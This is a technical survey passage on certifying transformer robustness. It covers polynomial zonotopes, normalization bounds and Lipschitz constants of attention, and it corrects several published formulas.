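Sums and products of polynomial forms are also polynomial forms, but softmax does not preserve this form. For two tokens, the attention weight is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Xie and Alanwar, in their work on Chebyshev polynomials, prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the curve of a sigmoid. The verifier must therefore approximate it with a polynomial and add a proven bound on the error.

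The usual choice is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's derivatives at one point. For a sigmoid expanded around 0, raising the degree makes the error larger once the input can move more than π (about 3.14) to either side. A Chebyshev polynomial approximates the function over the whole input range and has no such limit. On the test function 1/(1 + 25x²), with x between −1 and 1 and degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true output range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

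### Carrying equations along

In the DeepT example, we used the equation for the sum of the weights once, to eliminate a symbol. A *constrained* polynomial zonotope stores the equation, here 0.1e₂ + 0.2e₃ = 0, along with the form. Zhang and colleagues store the simplex constraint this way. Later additions, multiplications and affine maps change the coefficients of the symbols but not the symbols, so the equation still holds in every later layer.

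The price is that ranges are harder to compute. For an ordinary zonotope, the half-width of a coordinate is just the sum of the absolute weights in its row. With equations attached, finding a limit becomes an optimization problem, and Winninger and colleagues avoid solving it exactly. For one linear equation Σ Aᵢeᵢ = b and any number λ,

lower limit = c + λb − Σᵢ |Gᵢ − λAᵢ|

is a sound bound. For the weight a₂, λ = 0 ignores the equation and gives 0.1, while λ = 1 gives the exact minimum of 0.2. A search over λ can therefore stop at any time without making the bound false. It can still leave it loose: Winninger and colleagues found that large multipliers cause heavy over-approximation once a form has about 1,000 symbols, and they do not consider their method ready for large language models.

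Query–key products stay exact in these forms in the first block of a post-norm model, because queries and keys are affine functions of the perturbed embeddings and every score is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the input symbols. A pre-norm model first normalizes the embeddings, dividing them by a standard deviation that varies with the input. This division isn't a polynomial operation, so the queries and keys have error terms and their products are no longer exact. The same is true of post-norm models from the second block onward.

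Small error terms can greatly widen the bounds on a product. In one of the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested, leftover errors from normalization and ReLU made up about 6% of the forms entering the second layer but caused 49% of the width of its score differences. These errors are in a separate list of symbols that the multiplication rule bounds only by size. Moving them to the main list before each multiplication loses nothing and lets them cancel, although it makes the forms longer.

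Attention then multiplies varying weights by varying values. The simpler of the paper's two methods fixes each weight at the middle of its range, multiplies it by the polynomial for the value, and uses a box to bound what deviations from that midpoint could add. This loses the dependence between weights and values. The other method writes each weight as a linear function of the score changes plus an error term, so that weights and values share symbols. Together with the treatment of leftover errors and a more selective ReLU relaxation, it raised the certified rate in the second layer from 25% to 80% for models with 8 numbers per token, and from 4.2% to 75% for models with 16.

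However, the printed formula for that error term gives too small a value. For example, if two tokens have weights 0.1 and 0.9, and the first score rises by 0.1 while the second falls by 0.1, the linear function gives a first weight of 0.1180. The true weight is 0.1195, so the error is 0.0015, but the formula allows only 0.0009.

A second rule in the same paper can introduce a false dependency. When a constraint narrows the range of a quantity, the rule shrinks the weights of its error symbols until the form just covers the new range. Suppose y₁ = e₁ + 0.5e₂ and y₂ = e₁ + 0.5e₃, where e₂ and e₃ are error symbols, and a constraint shows that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Since e₁ alone covers that range, the rule deletes e₂ and e₃, which leaves y₁ = y₂. But the original forms and the constraint also allow y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.

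That affects how to interpret the following widths, which are averages over five inputs for the two-layer encoder with eight numbers per token. The constrained version uses the shrinking rule.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.88 | 127.5 | 2,767 |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | 0.49 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The unconstrained polynomial zonotope gives bounds about 70 times as tight as interval bounds for the smallest perturbation set, but 36 times as loose for the largest. A likely cause is the linear approximation used to pass the zonotope through normalization, because its error grows with the square of the set's width. Tracking dependencies doesn't guarantee a tighter bound once approximation errors dominate.

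### Which symbols to keep

Multiplying a varying matrix by a varying vector, as when attention weights multiply values, can sharply increase the number of generators. According to *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026), if the matrix has L generators and the vector has h, the result can have h + L + Lh. With 100 of each, the result can have 10,200, and products in the next block multiply that number again.

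Verifiers control this growth by *order reduction*. Zhang and colleagues sort the product terms by total absolute weight, keep the k largest and box the rest, merging them into one fresh symbol per coordinate by the safe rule given earlier. Keeping every term makes the product exact, and keeping none leaves only a box for the quadratic part. In their tests, k = 16 with constraint tightening was enough for nearly exact results.

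Boxing loses track of which coordinates move together, and it can also lose information about sign. For example, the term 0.1e₁² lies between 0 and 0.1, but boxing can replace it with a range of −0.1 to 0.1. Ladner and Althoff instead move half of the term's coefficient into the centre, which gives the correct range, half as wide.

The place where a verifier reduces the symbols matters as much as the number it keeps, because of the skip path. Let x = e₁ + 0.1e₂ and let the block compute x − 0.9x, so that the true range is −0.11 to 0.11. Suppose the verifier replaces e₂ with a fresh e₃ before the paths split. Both paths then contain e₃, it cancels like any other symbol, and the range stays exact. If the verifier makes the replacement only inside the branch, the result is

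0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.09e₃

with a range of −0.29 to 0.29. The bound is still sound, but it is 2.6 times as wide.

Recurrent models read a text one token at a time and update a single state vector. They illustrate how limiting the number of zonotope symbols affects bounds over many steps, but they use no attention, so the results don't transfer directly to transformers. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) perturbed one token and measured how the certified radius changed with that token's distance from the end of the text. On LSTM and GRU networks, which have gated cells, boxes reached their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. With zonotopes, the certified radius stayed positive at greater distances, and allowing more symbols extended this range. The tests covered distances up to 1,024 tokens.

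One of their constructed examples has exact numbers. Each step multiplies a two-number state by

0.6 × [1 1; −1 1]

and adds a small disturbance of size at most ε. The multiplication rotates the state and shortens it by 15%, so its length never exceeds 4.7ε. The box grows by about 20% per step, and after 50 steps its half-width is about 22,750ε. This is the wrapping effect, which noise symbols avoid.

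In other recurrent models, such as Mamba, carrying extra zonotope symbols from one step to the next does not tighten the bounds. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by its own non-negative factor, so the update involves no rotation or cancellation. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes therefore lose no precision over time beyond what they lose in computing each step's factors and inputs.

### Linearizing the whole stack at once

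Another way to prevent symbol growth is to skip the intermediate forms. Let f be the function computed by all the blocks up to some layer. Zhang and colleagues compute its Jacobian J at the unperturbed input x₀, which is the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input. They then write

f(x₀ + εe) = f(x₀) + εJe + remainder

This *Jacobian zonotope* has one symbol per input coordinate, however many blocks f contains. To reduce the number of symbols further, the method keeps only the columns of J with the largest entries and moves the others into the remainder. Contributions from the skip path and the branch have already cancelled in J. For twelve copies of the block x − 0.9x in sequence, J is 10⁻¹².

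At every layer of a four-layer toy transformer, certified rates with this construction were within 7.5 percentage points of the limit set by attacks. Passing constrained forms through one block at a time certified nothing in the third and fourth layers.

But the linear part describes only the slope at x₀, and the network's slope changes across the perturbation set. Taylor's theorem limits the error in output i to

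ε × (largest value of ‖∇fᵢ(z) − ∇fᵢ(x₀)‖₁ over all z in the set)

where ∇fᵢ is row i of the Jacobian. Proving a limit on this quantity is itself a certification problem, and it needs ranges for the activations in every block, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Near a ReLU's kink, the error can be as large as the linear part. At x₀ = 0.01 with ε = 0.1, the slope is 1 at the centre and 0 for negative inputs, so both the linear part and the error limit equal 0.1.

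Zhang and colleagues give a closed-form limit based on Lipschitz constants, but in practice they use an estimate from sampled points, which is not guaranteed to hold between those points. On the four-layer model, the estimate was never more than 1.33% of the closed-form limit, so using the limit would have made the remainder at least 75 times as large.

Even with a correct limit for each output, the printed construction can understate the error in the difference between two coordinates. To keep the forms short, it ties a token's whole remainder vector to one symbol, which assumes that the errors in all its coordinates rise and fall together. If two coordinates each have an error of up to 0.1, their errors may be 0.1 and −0.1, a difference of 0.2, but with one shared symbol the computed difference is zero. A separate symbol for each coordinate would be sound but would make the forms longer.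 Attacks did not contradict any of the certificates that Zhang and colleagues report, but failed attacks can't replace the missing step in the proof.

### Zonotopes compared with backward bounds

Zonotopes and backward propagation both handle affine layers and skip connections without loss, so they differ at the nonlinear steps. Backward propagation has an advantage at a ReLU because its upper and lower bounding lines can have different slopes. For x − ReLU(x), it gave the exact upper limit of 0, while the zonotope gave 0.5.

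Backward propagation can also win on products. For qk, the fast zonotope rule gives the same lower bound as the average of the two lower planes, L₁ and L₂, and the same upper bound as the average of the two upper planes. The precise rule improves on this only if the two factors share symbols. Take the earlier example with q between 1 and 3 and k between −1 and 2, varying independently. The true minimum of qk + q is 0, and the plane L₁ finds it. In symbols, the expression is

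3 + 1.5e₁ + 3e₂ + 1.5e₁e₂

and its term-by-term lower limit is −3. A polynomial zonotope holds this expression exactly and still returns −3 unless it uses a better method to compute the range. Even plain intervals find the exact minimum if we write the expression as q(k + 1).

The advantage shifts to the polynomial method when queries and keys depend on the same inputs. An attention score is a sum of products over the coordinates of a head. The polynomial method adds up the coefficients of each pair of symbols before taking absolute values, so contributions from different coordinates can cancel, whereas planes bound each product separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the polynomial method's range for the quadratic part of a score is never wider than the range from a standard estimate for linear relaxations. This doesn't extend to the complete score, as the last example shows, because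 the linear and quadratic terms may also offset each other.

In the first layer of small models, where the polynomials are exact, the gains are substantial. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the most-attended token stays the same throughout the perturbation set. On a model with 16 numbers per token and 160 test cases at each of six radii, the polynomial method certified every case in which the attack search found no counterexample. CROWN, the backward method, certified a share that was about 28 percentage points lower on average. The polynomial upper limit on these score differences was within 0.5% of the worst value found by an attack with 200 restarts, so a tighter bound could improve on it very little.

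## Which activation bounds hold for every input?

All the bounds so far depend on a perturbation set. Other bounds depend only on a model's architecture and weights, so they hold for every prompt. The first of these comes from normalization.

### The limit that normalization sets

Without its learned scale and shift, layer normalization turns a vector x with d entries into z = (x − μ)/σ. Subtracting the mean μ makes the entries of z sum to zero, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes their squares sum to d.

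Together these two facts limit every entry. If the first entry is z₁, the other d − 1 entries sum to −z₁. Their squares have the smallest sum when they are all equal, and that sum is z₁²/(d − 1). Therefore

z₁² + z₁²/(d − 1) ≤ d

which simplifies to z₁² ≤ d − 1. No entry can be larger than √(d − 1) in absolute value, or about 27.7 for d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. Some vectors reach this limit exactly. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so its first entry becomes 0.75/0.433 = √3.

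With the learned scale γ and shift β, output k stays within |γₖ|√(d − 1) of βₖ. Implementations add a small constant, usually 10⁻⁵, to the variance, although the original definition had none, as *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes. This only makes the denominator larger, so the bound still holds.

RMS normalization, the main alternative, divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The squared outputs still sum to d, but the outputs need not sum to zero, so the limit on each output's absolute value is √d. At d = 768 the two limits differ by less than 0.02.

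Both operations project a vector onto a sphere of radius √d, and the learned scale stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes. The sphere is a much stronger constraint than the separate limits on the entries. Suppose a neuron adds the first 384 entries of z and subtracts the other 384. The separate limits allow a result of 768 × 27.7, or about 21,270. On the sphere, a weighted sum w · z can't exceed √d times the length of w, which here is √768 × √768 = 768. The sum reaches this maximum when the first 384 entries are 1 and the rest are −1.

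Interval arithmetic does not recover these limits. LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, a set of interval rules with machine-checked soundness proofs, computes intervals for the mean, the variance and the quotient one after another. If every entry of x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval for the difference between an entry and the mean is −0.2 to 0.2, and the variance can be zero because all the entries may be equal. No vector has both a difference of 0.2 and zero variance. Even with the best rule for each step, though, interval arithmetic divides 0.2 by the smallest possible denominator, √(10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0032, and so allows a normalized entry of 63.

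A verifier can safely discard any part of a computed range that lies beyond the universal limit. In the certified interpretability tests by Zhang and colleagues, this tightening changed nothing at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05 it cut the average output width from 196.7 to 7.7, close to the earlier figure of 8.3 for ε = 0.1. At these two larger values, the bound hardly depends on ε because it comes mostly from the normalization limit rather than from the input.

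### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Attention outputs are also bounded for every input, because the simplex constraint makes each output a weighted average of the values. If three tokens have the values 2, 5 and 9 in some coordinate, the output there lies between 2 and 9, whatever the scores are. If the verifier has only an interval for each value, the output lies between the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit. The greedy procedure for softmax gives the same interval if it has no information about the weights, and a tighter one if it has some. The output vector also can't be longer than the longest value vector, however many tokens the prompt contains.

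In a pre-norm model, these two limits bound every branch. Each branch reads a normalized vector, whose length is at most

R = √d · max|γₖ| + ‖β‖

Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A head h applies its value matrix, takes an average and applies its output matrix. If Wₕ is the product of those two matrices, then

‖attention branch‖ ≤ R · (‖W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ + …), with one term per head

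ReLU never lengthens a vector, so for a feed-forward layer with matrices A and B and biases a and b,

‖feed-forward branch‖ ≤ ‖B‖(‖A‖R + ‖a‖) + ‖b‖

Each branch therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the residual stream vector, no matter how long the vector already is. The starting vector comes from a finite list of token and position embeddings, so its length has a maximum. The length of the stream vector is at most that maximum plus one constant per branch, so the bound grows additively with depth.

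For example, a model might have d = 768, γ = 1 everywhere, and no shifts or biases, with head norms that sum to 2 in each block and feed-forward matrices that both have norm 2. In each block, attention then adds at most 55 to the length and the feed-forward layer at most 111, so 12 blocks add at most about 2,000. Without normalization, the same reasoning would let each block multiply the length by (1 + 2)(1 + 4) = 15, or by about 10¹⁴ over 12 blocks. In models that also normalize the branch's output, the scale and shift of that second normalization bound the output regardless of the size of the weight matrices.

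### A bound on the logits

A language model multiplies its last vector by an unembedding matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* (Ganapavarapu, 2025) extends the additive argument to this step. Each block's update lies in a ball, so the final residual stream lies in the set of all sums of one point from each ball. The unembedding matrix turns the balls into ellipsoids, so the logits lie in the set of all sums of one point from each ellipsoid.

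The derivation has several gaps, most of which are easy to fill. It leaves out the learned shift, which adds ‖β‖ to R. It also describes every branch as two linear maps with an elementwise function between them. That is true of the feed-forward layer but not of attention, which needs the weighted-average argument instead. The embedding needs its own bound because it is not the output of a branch.

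A larger problem is that the formula applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream, but language models normally normalize it once more first. Normalization can lengthen a short vector, so the published set may not contain such a model's logits. The post gives no numbers for a real model. It suggests that each block's ellipsoid limits how far that block can move the logits, but the ellipsoid limits only the block's direct contribution, because the block also changes the inputs to later blocks.

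The final normalization in fact makes the bound simpler. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that the logits lie on a single ellipsoid, because they are a linear map of points on a sphere plus a constant. The bound on them therefore doesn't grow with depth. For two tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix are u and v, with no separate output bias, the difference between their logits stays within

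√d · ‖γ · (u − v)‖

of the constant (u − v) · β, where γ multiplies entry by entry.

If d = 768 and the length in this formula is 1, the difference can vary by 27.7 in either direction. With no shift, either token could be about a trillion times as probable as the other. Because this range is the same for every prompt, proving which token is more probable for a particular prompt, or that it stays more probable after a small change, requires bounds that depend on the prompt. Universal bounds are mainly useful for capping those prompt-specific bounds and as activation ranges in sensitivity calculations.

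### Why a bounded output can still be sensitive

A limit on the size of an output doesn't limit how fast it changes. Normalize the two-entry vector (t, −t) with a stabilizer of 10⁻⁵. The first entry becomes

t / √(t² + 10⁻⁵)

which always lies between −1 and 1. As t goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the result goes from −0.95 to 0.95, almost its whole range. As t goes from 1 to 1.02, it changes by less than 0.00001.

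Normalization ignores the overall scale of its input. Apart from the stabilizer, multiplying x by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes. A fixed step is therefore relatively larger when the entries of x are close together. The matrix of slopes, before the learned scale, is

(1/σ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

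where 1 is the vector of ones and σ includes the stabilizer. The two subtracted terms remove or weaken changes that only shift or rescale x. In all other directions the slope is 1/σ. Since σ can't fall below √(10⁻⁵), the slope is at most about 316 times the largest learned scale, and it reaches that value if all the entries of x are equal and the learned scales are too. Without the stabilizer it would have no upper limit.

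A verifier can get a tighter bound for a given perturbation set by proving a lower limit on σ. If σ is at least 0.5 throughout the set, the slope is at most twice the learned scale. Normalization also reduces the sensitivity of attention by keeping the norm of its input bounded. According to *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, the local sensitivity of attention is directly related to that norm.

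For post-norm models, Zhang and colleagues show that the range of coordinate k at the end of every block has width at most 2|γₖ|√(d − 1), regardless of the model's depth. This limit doesn't apply inside a block. The drawback of post-norm is that every change, including one carried by the skip path, passes through each normalization, so a worst-case calculation multiplies the normalizations' slopes across blocks.

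In a pre-norm model, the skip path passes a change through unaltered, and the normalization's slope affects only the branches, but the bound on the residual stream's norm grows with depth. A stream with a larger norm often has a larger σ, which would make later branches less sensitive. The additive bound can't prove this because it gives only an upper bound on σ.

### Verified models that skip the division

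Several verification studies avoid the problem by changing the model. Shi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with

γ · (x − μ) + β

because the standard version made their bounds loose. Computing σ involves squaring xᵢ − μ, and their linear lower bound on the square is exactly zero whenever the range of xᵢ − μ crosses zero. If this happens for many entries, the lower limit on σ becomes very small and the limits on the normalized output become very wide.

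They trained models with each version to measure the effect. The table compares the average ℓ2 radii and nearest flips for standard models with those given earlier, which are for models without the division.

| Data set | Layers | Certified radius, standard | Nearest flip, standard | Certified radius, no division | Nearest flip, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
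| Yelp | 2 | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| SST | 1 | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.315 | 0.628 |

The two versions differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point. The distances to the nearest flip suggest that their embeddings are on different scales, so the radii are easier to compare as a share of those distances. The certified radius is 0.02% to 0.13% of the distance to the nearest flip with the division, and 14% to 69% without it.

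Later studies made the same change. Zhang and colleagues removed the division in GaLileo and report that Bonaert and colleagues did so in DeepT. Liu and colleagues used normalization without the variance in their models with one to six layers, though they don't say so of TinyBERT. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, removed the division and also replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute, so that an optimizer could compute the exact radius. On a task that predicts when a car will leave its lane, their transformers with both changes tended to be less robust than feed-forward networks of similar size, despite generally higher accuracy. The certified interpretability work keeps the division and uses the trained model's own stabilizer.

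Certificates for the simplified models are valid, and comparing two methods on the same simplified model is fair. But the radii don't apply to a standard transformer, even one with the same accuracy. The large gains from better softmax and product bounds, such as GaLileo's on six-layer models, also come from networks that omit one of the hardest steps.

Removing the division makes the step linear, so zonotopes and backward propagation handle it exactly, and its slope never exceeds the largest learned scale. However, its output then grows in proportion to its input, so the limit of √(d − 1) no longer applies. The additive limit on a pre-norm residual stream no longer applies either, because each branch's output can now grow with the stream.

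## How far can a change at the input move the output?

To limit how fast an output can change, we need a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a function f on a region S, this is the smallest number K for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every u and v in S

The function x² has a local Lipschitz constant of 2r between −r and r but no global one, because its slope grows without limit. In this section, distances are ℓ2 distances over all tokens together unless stated otherwise, and matrix norms are spectral norms.

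The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function on a convex region equals the largest norm of the function's Jacobian in that region. A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

### Sums, compositions and residual blocks

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is usually impractical, so people bound it using the constants of its parts. If f has constant K and g has constant L, their composition has constant at most KL and their sum has constant at most K + L. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove both rules in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and list the constants of common layers. A linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix. ReLU has a constant of 1, and GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use instead, has a constant of about 1.13. Softmax has a constant of exactly ½, although many papers have used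 1.

In a residual block x + f(x), the skip connection has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if the branch f has constant L, the block's constant is at most 1 + L. A 12-layer transformer has 24 such blocks. If every branch has constant L, the bound for the whole stack is (1 + L)²⁴, which is about 16.8 million for L = 1 and about 9.85 for L = 0.1.

Luo and colleagues also give a bound for any network without loops, found by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the results. With 24 branches of constant 1, every path contributes 1, so the bound is the number of paths. For a chain of residual blocks, this sum equals the block-by-block product, because expanding (1 + L)²⁴ produces one term per path. Luo and colleagues describe the product as significantly tighter than the sum, but for such a chain it is only faster to compute.

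A block reaches 1 + L when its branch responds to some input change as strongly as it can and in the same direction as the change. With some nonlinear branches, the block only approaches this value. The next table gives the true constants of stacks of 24 identical linear blocks whose branches always respond in the stated direction. For every direction, the rule gives the values in the top row.

| Direction of the branch's response | L = 1 | L = 0.1 |
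|---|---|---|
| Same as the change | 16.8 million | 9.85 |
| At right angles to it | 4,096 | 1.13 |
| Opposite to it | 0 | 0.08 |

A Lipschitz constant bounds the size of a response but not its direction, so the calculation misses the cancellation in the bottom row. It gives the earlier block x − 0.9x a constant of 1.9 instead of 0.1, which is too large by the same factor of 19 as the range from interval arithmetic.

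The product can be loose even when every block's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 + L. Suppose one block doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second alone, and the next block does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they double every vector, so their combined constant is 2. The product would be exact only if the first block mapped the direction it stretches most to the direction the second block stretches most.

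### Why attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention is not globally Lipschitz. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kim and colleagues showed the Lipschitz constant grows without bound as the inputs get larger.

An example with three tokens shows why. The tokens are the numbers 0, t and −t, and all the weight matrices equal 1, so the score between two tokens is their product. The first token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0 and all its attention weights are ⅓. Its output is the average of the three values, which is 0.

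Now set t = 100 and move the first token from 0 to 0.01. Its scores with the other two tokens become 1 and −1, and their weights become 0.67 and 0.09. The output jumps to 57.5, which is 5,750 times the size of the change. For any t, the slope at the starting point is

(1 + 2t²)/3

so doubling t roughly quadruples the sensitivity. The factor t comes in twice, because large keys turn a small change in the query into a large change in the scores, and large values then turn the change in the weights into a large change in the output. No constant covers every t.

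Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, write out the attention Jacobian for the general case. The part that comes from the query contains the matrix

Xᵀ M X

where X has one row per token and M is the matrix of softmax slopes for one row of attention weights. Multiplied out, this is the variance of the tokens under those weights. It grows with the square of the distance between the tokens that receive attention, and it vanishes if they are all identical.

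If every token's length is at most r, as normalization ensures in a pre-norm transformer, the variance is also bounded and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Bounds that depend on length and size

Suppose there are N tokens, none longer than r, and let A = W_QᵀW_K/√n, so that the score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀAxⱼ. Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved that the constant of a single attention head is then at most

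√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖²r⁴(4N + 1) + N)

For large inputs, this grows with r² and √N. The r² has the same source as the t² in the example. The √N arises because many positions can attend to the same token. If all N positions copy one token and it moves by a distance of 1, then N outputs each move by 1, and the total distance is √N.

Meyer and colleagues report that this rate of growth with N is unavoidable up to a certain sequence length,

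N ≤ 1 + exp(2r²γ)

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. With r²γ = 5, for example, this covers sequences of up to about 22,000 tokens. They also cite a bound that doesn't depend on length:

‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖r²) · exp(2‖A‖r²)

The length-independent bound is useful only for inputs with small norms. If ‖A‖r² = 1, it is tighter than the √N bound for sequences longer than 58 tokens. If ‖A‖r² = 5, it is tighter only for sequences longer than about 410 million tokens.

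Neither formula uses the attention weights. The bound that Yudin and colleagues propose does. At a given input X, with P as the matrix of attention weights and Mᵢ as the matrix of softmax slopes for row i, the norm of the Jacobian is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max ‖Mᵢ‖)

The term ‖P‖ covers changes that pass through the values. The other term covers changes that pass through the scores, and it has a factor of 2 because each token serves as both a query and a key. To bound ‖Mᵢ‖ they need only the largest weight p and the second largest weight q in the row:

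‖Mᵢ‖ ≤ p(1 − p + q)

This reaches its maximum of ½ when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is 1/N when N tokens share the attention equally and 0 when one token receives all of it. A small change in the scores therefore has the most effect when attention is split almost evenly between two tokens.

The table applies the bounds to the three-token example with t = 10. It includes an older bound by Hu and colleagues, which grows roughly with N² times the squared length of the whole input, and a variant that Yudin and colleagues derive for all inputs with tokens no longer than r:

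√N · ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2r²‖A‖)

| Bound | Value | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| True norm of the Jacobian | 67 | this input |
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention weights | 134 | this input |
| Yudin and colleagues, variant | 348 | all tokens up to length 10 |
| Castin and colleagues | 625 | all tokens up to length 10 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4,800 | a very small ball around this input |

The variant is always tighter than the bound of Castin and colleagues, though usually by less than a factor of two. The bound with attention weights is not always the tightest, because ‖X‖² can be as large as Nr² when all the tokens point in nearly the same direction, even though a component shared by all tokens adds nothing to their variance.

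In a 2026 revision, Yudin and colleagues tested the bounds on ViT-L, a large pre-trained vision transformer that treats an image as 196 patches. They measured the true norm of the attention Jacobian for every head and layer on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared it with each bound. Their bound was the closest by a considerable margin. They also tested the bounds on the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles both images and text, using 100 images of about 1,500 tokens each. Their bound was again the smallest, but the true norm was impractical to compute, so this test doesn't show how close the bound is. Both comparisons evaluate the Jacobian only at the images themselves, so they certify nothing about nearby images.

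### Bounding the skip connection and the branch together

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* introduces LoFAST, a bound on how far the output can move from its unperturbed value when the input X is perturbed within a radius ε. A Lipschitz constant would also limit the distance between any two perturbed outputs, but proving robustness doesn't require that. If the output moves by at most δ, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2 · δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than √2 · δ.

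LoFAST splits the change in the output of an attention block into two parts. One is the change that would occur if the attention weights stayed fixed. Attention is then linear, so the method combines the skip connection and all the heads into one matrix and computes its norm, ζ. This part of the change is at most ζε, and no smaller bound is possible. If one head makes every token attend only to itself and multiplies it by −0.9, ζ is 0.1, while bounding the skip connection and the head separately gives 1.9.

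The rest of the change comes from the weights themselves. For each head it is at most

ε · (‖AXᵀ‖ + ‖XA‖ + ε‖A‖) · (‖XV‖ + ε‖V‖)

where V is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The factor in the middle limits the change in the scores, and the last factor limits the size of the perturbed values. LoFAST simply adds this part to ζε, so any cancellation between the two is lost.

The formula uses a softmax constant of 1. Using ½ instead would halve the contribution from changing weights without any drawback. In the three-token example, for very small ε, it would reduce the total from about 401ε to 201ε. That is still looser than the 134 in the table, because LoFAST doesn't account for softmax being flatter for some attention weights than for others.

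In practice the part with fixed weights can matter more. In vision transformers with small inputs to attention, LoFAST's limit for small perturbations was close to the largest change an attack could find. The limit became looser as the inputs grew, because the contribution from changing weights contains the norm of X twice.

### When constants can be multiplied

Each local constant holds only on its own region. Suppose layer 1 has constant L₁ on the perturbation set S, and layer 2 has constant L₂ on some region T. The product L₁L₂ is a sound bound if T provably contains every output of layer 1 on S. Similarly, every later layer needs a constant that holds on a region containing everything the earlier layers can produce from S.

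Suppose layer 1 computes 3x for x between −1 and 1, and layer 2 squares the result. Layer 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and produces values from −3 to 3, where squaring has a constant of 6. The product is 18, which is also the true constant of 9x² on the original interval. Using the constant for squaring on the interval from −1 to 1, which is 2, would give an incorrect bound of 6.

LoFAST meets the condition by working from the first layer to the last. It uses its bound for layer 1 to find a ball that contains all of that layer's possible outputs, then bounds layer 2 over that ball. The regions could instead be computed with intervals or zonotopes. If the constant comes from the largest norm of the Jacobian, the region should also be convex. The set of possible outputs can be nonconvex, so the verifier encloses it in a ball or a box.

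A slope measured at one point doesn't meet the condition, however accurate it is. In the three-token example with t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 1 makes it give more than 99.98% of its attention to the second token. The slope of its output with respect to its own value is then only 0.009. If that slope held everywhere, moving the token back to 0 would change the output by 0.009. Instead, the output falls from almost 10 to 0, because attention becomes evenly divided along the way, and the slope there is 67.

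The same problem affects the bound with attention weights. Yudin and colleagues prove it at a single input and note that continuity gives a local constant nearby. To get an actual number, however, we need limits on ‖X‖, ‖P‖ and the softmax slopes that hold throughout the region. Luo and colleagues reproduce the formula as a bound on the Lipschitz constant without naming any region, and in that form it is not a valid bound. One sound repair is to replace each varying term with its worst case. In a ball of radius ε around X₀, the constant is at most

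‖W_V‖ · (√N + (‖X₀‖ + ε)²‖A‖)

This loses the information about the attention weights that made the original bound tight. Certified ranges for the weights would recover some of it.

The largest slope over many sampled points can also fall well below the true constant. With t = 100, the slope reaches 6,667 when the first token is at 0, but it exceeds half that value only within about 0.013 of 0. If we pick 100 random positions between −1 and 1, there is a 28% chance that all of them miss this range, and the estimate will then be less than half the true constant. With more coordinates, random samples are usually even less likely to land in such steep regions. A gradient search for the steepest point may do better than random sampling, but it still gives only a lower bound on the constant, just as an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst output.

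In pre-norm models, normalization limits the length of the tokens that enter attention. An attention constant computed for the largest allowed length therefore holds for every prompt, without any information about earlier layers. Each branch also includes the normalization itself, whose maximum slope is about 316 when the learned scales are 1, so the branch has a finite global constant even though attention alone has none.

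The resulting bound is sound but too large to be useful. For 196 tokens of width 768 and single-head attention with ‖A‖ = 0.1 and value and output matrices of norm 1, the variant bound gives attention a constant of 2,164, so the branch has a constant of about 684,000. Twelve such residual blocks, without any feed-forward layers, give a product of about 10⁷⁰. Proving that the standard deviation in every normalization is at least 0.5 would lower the product only to about 4 × 10⁴³.

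### Products, Jacobians and backward bounds

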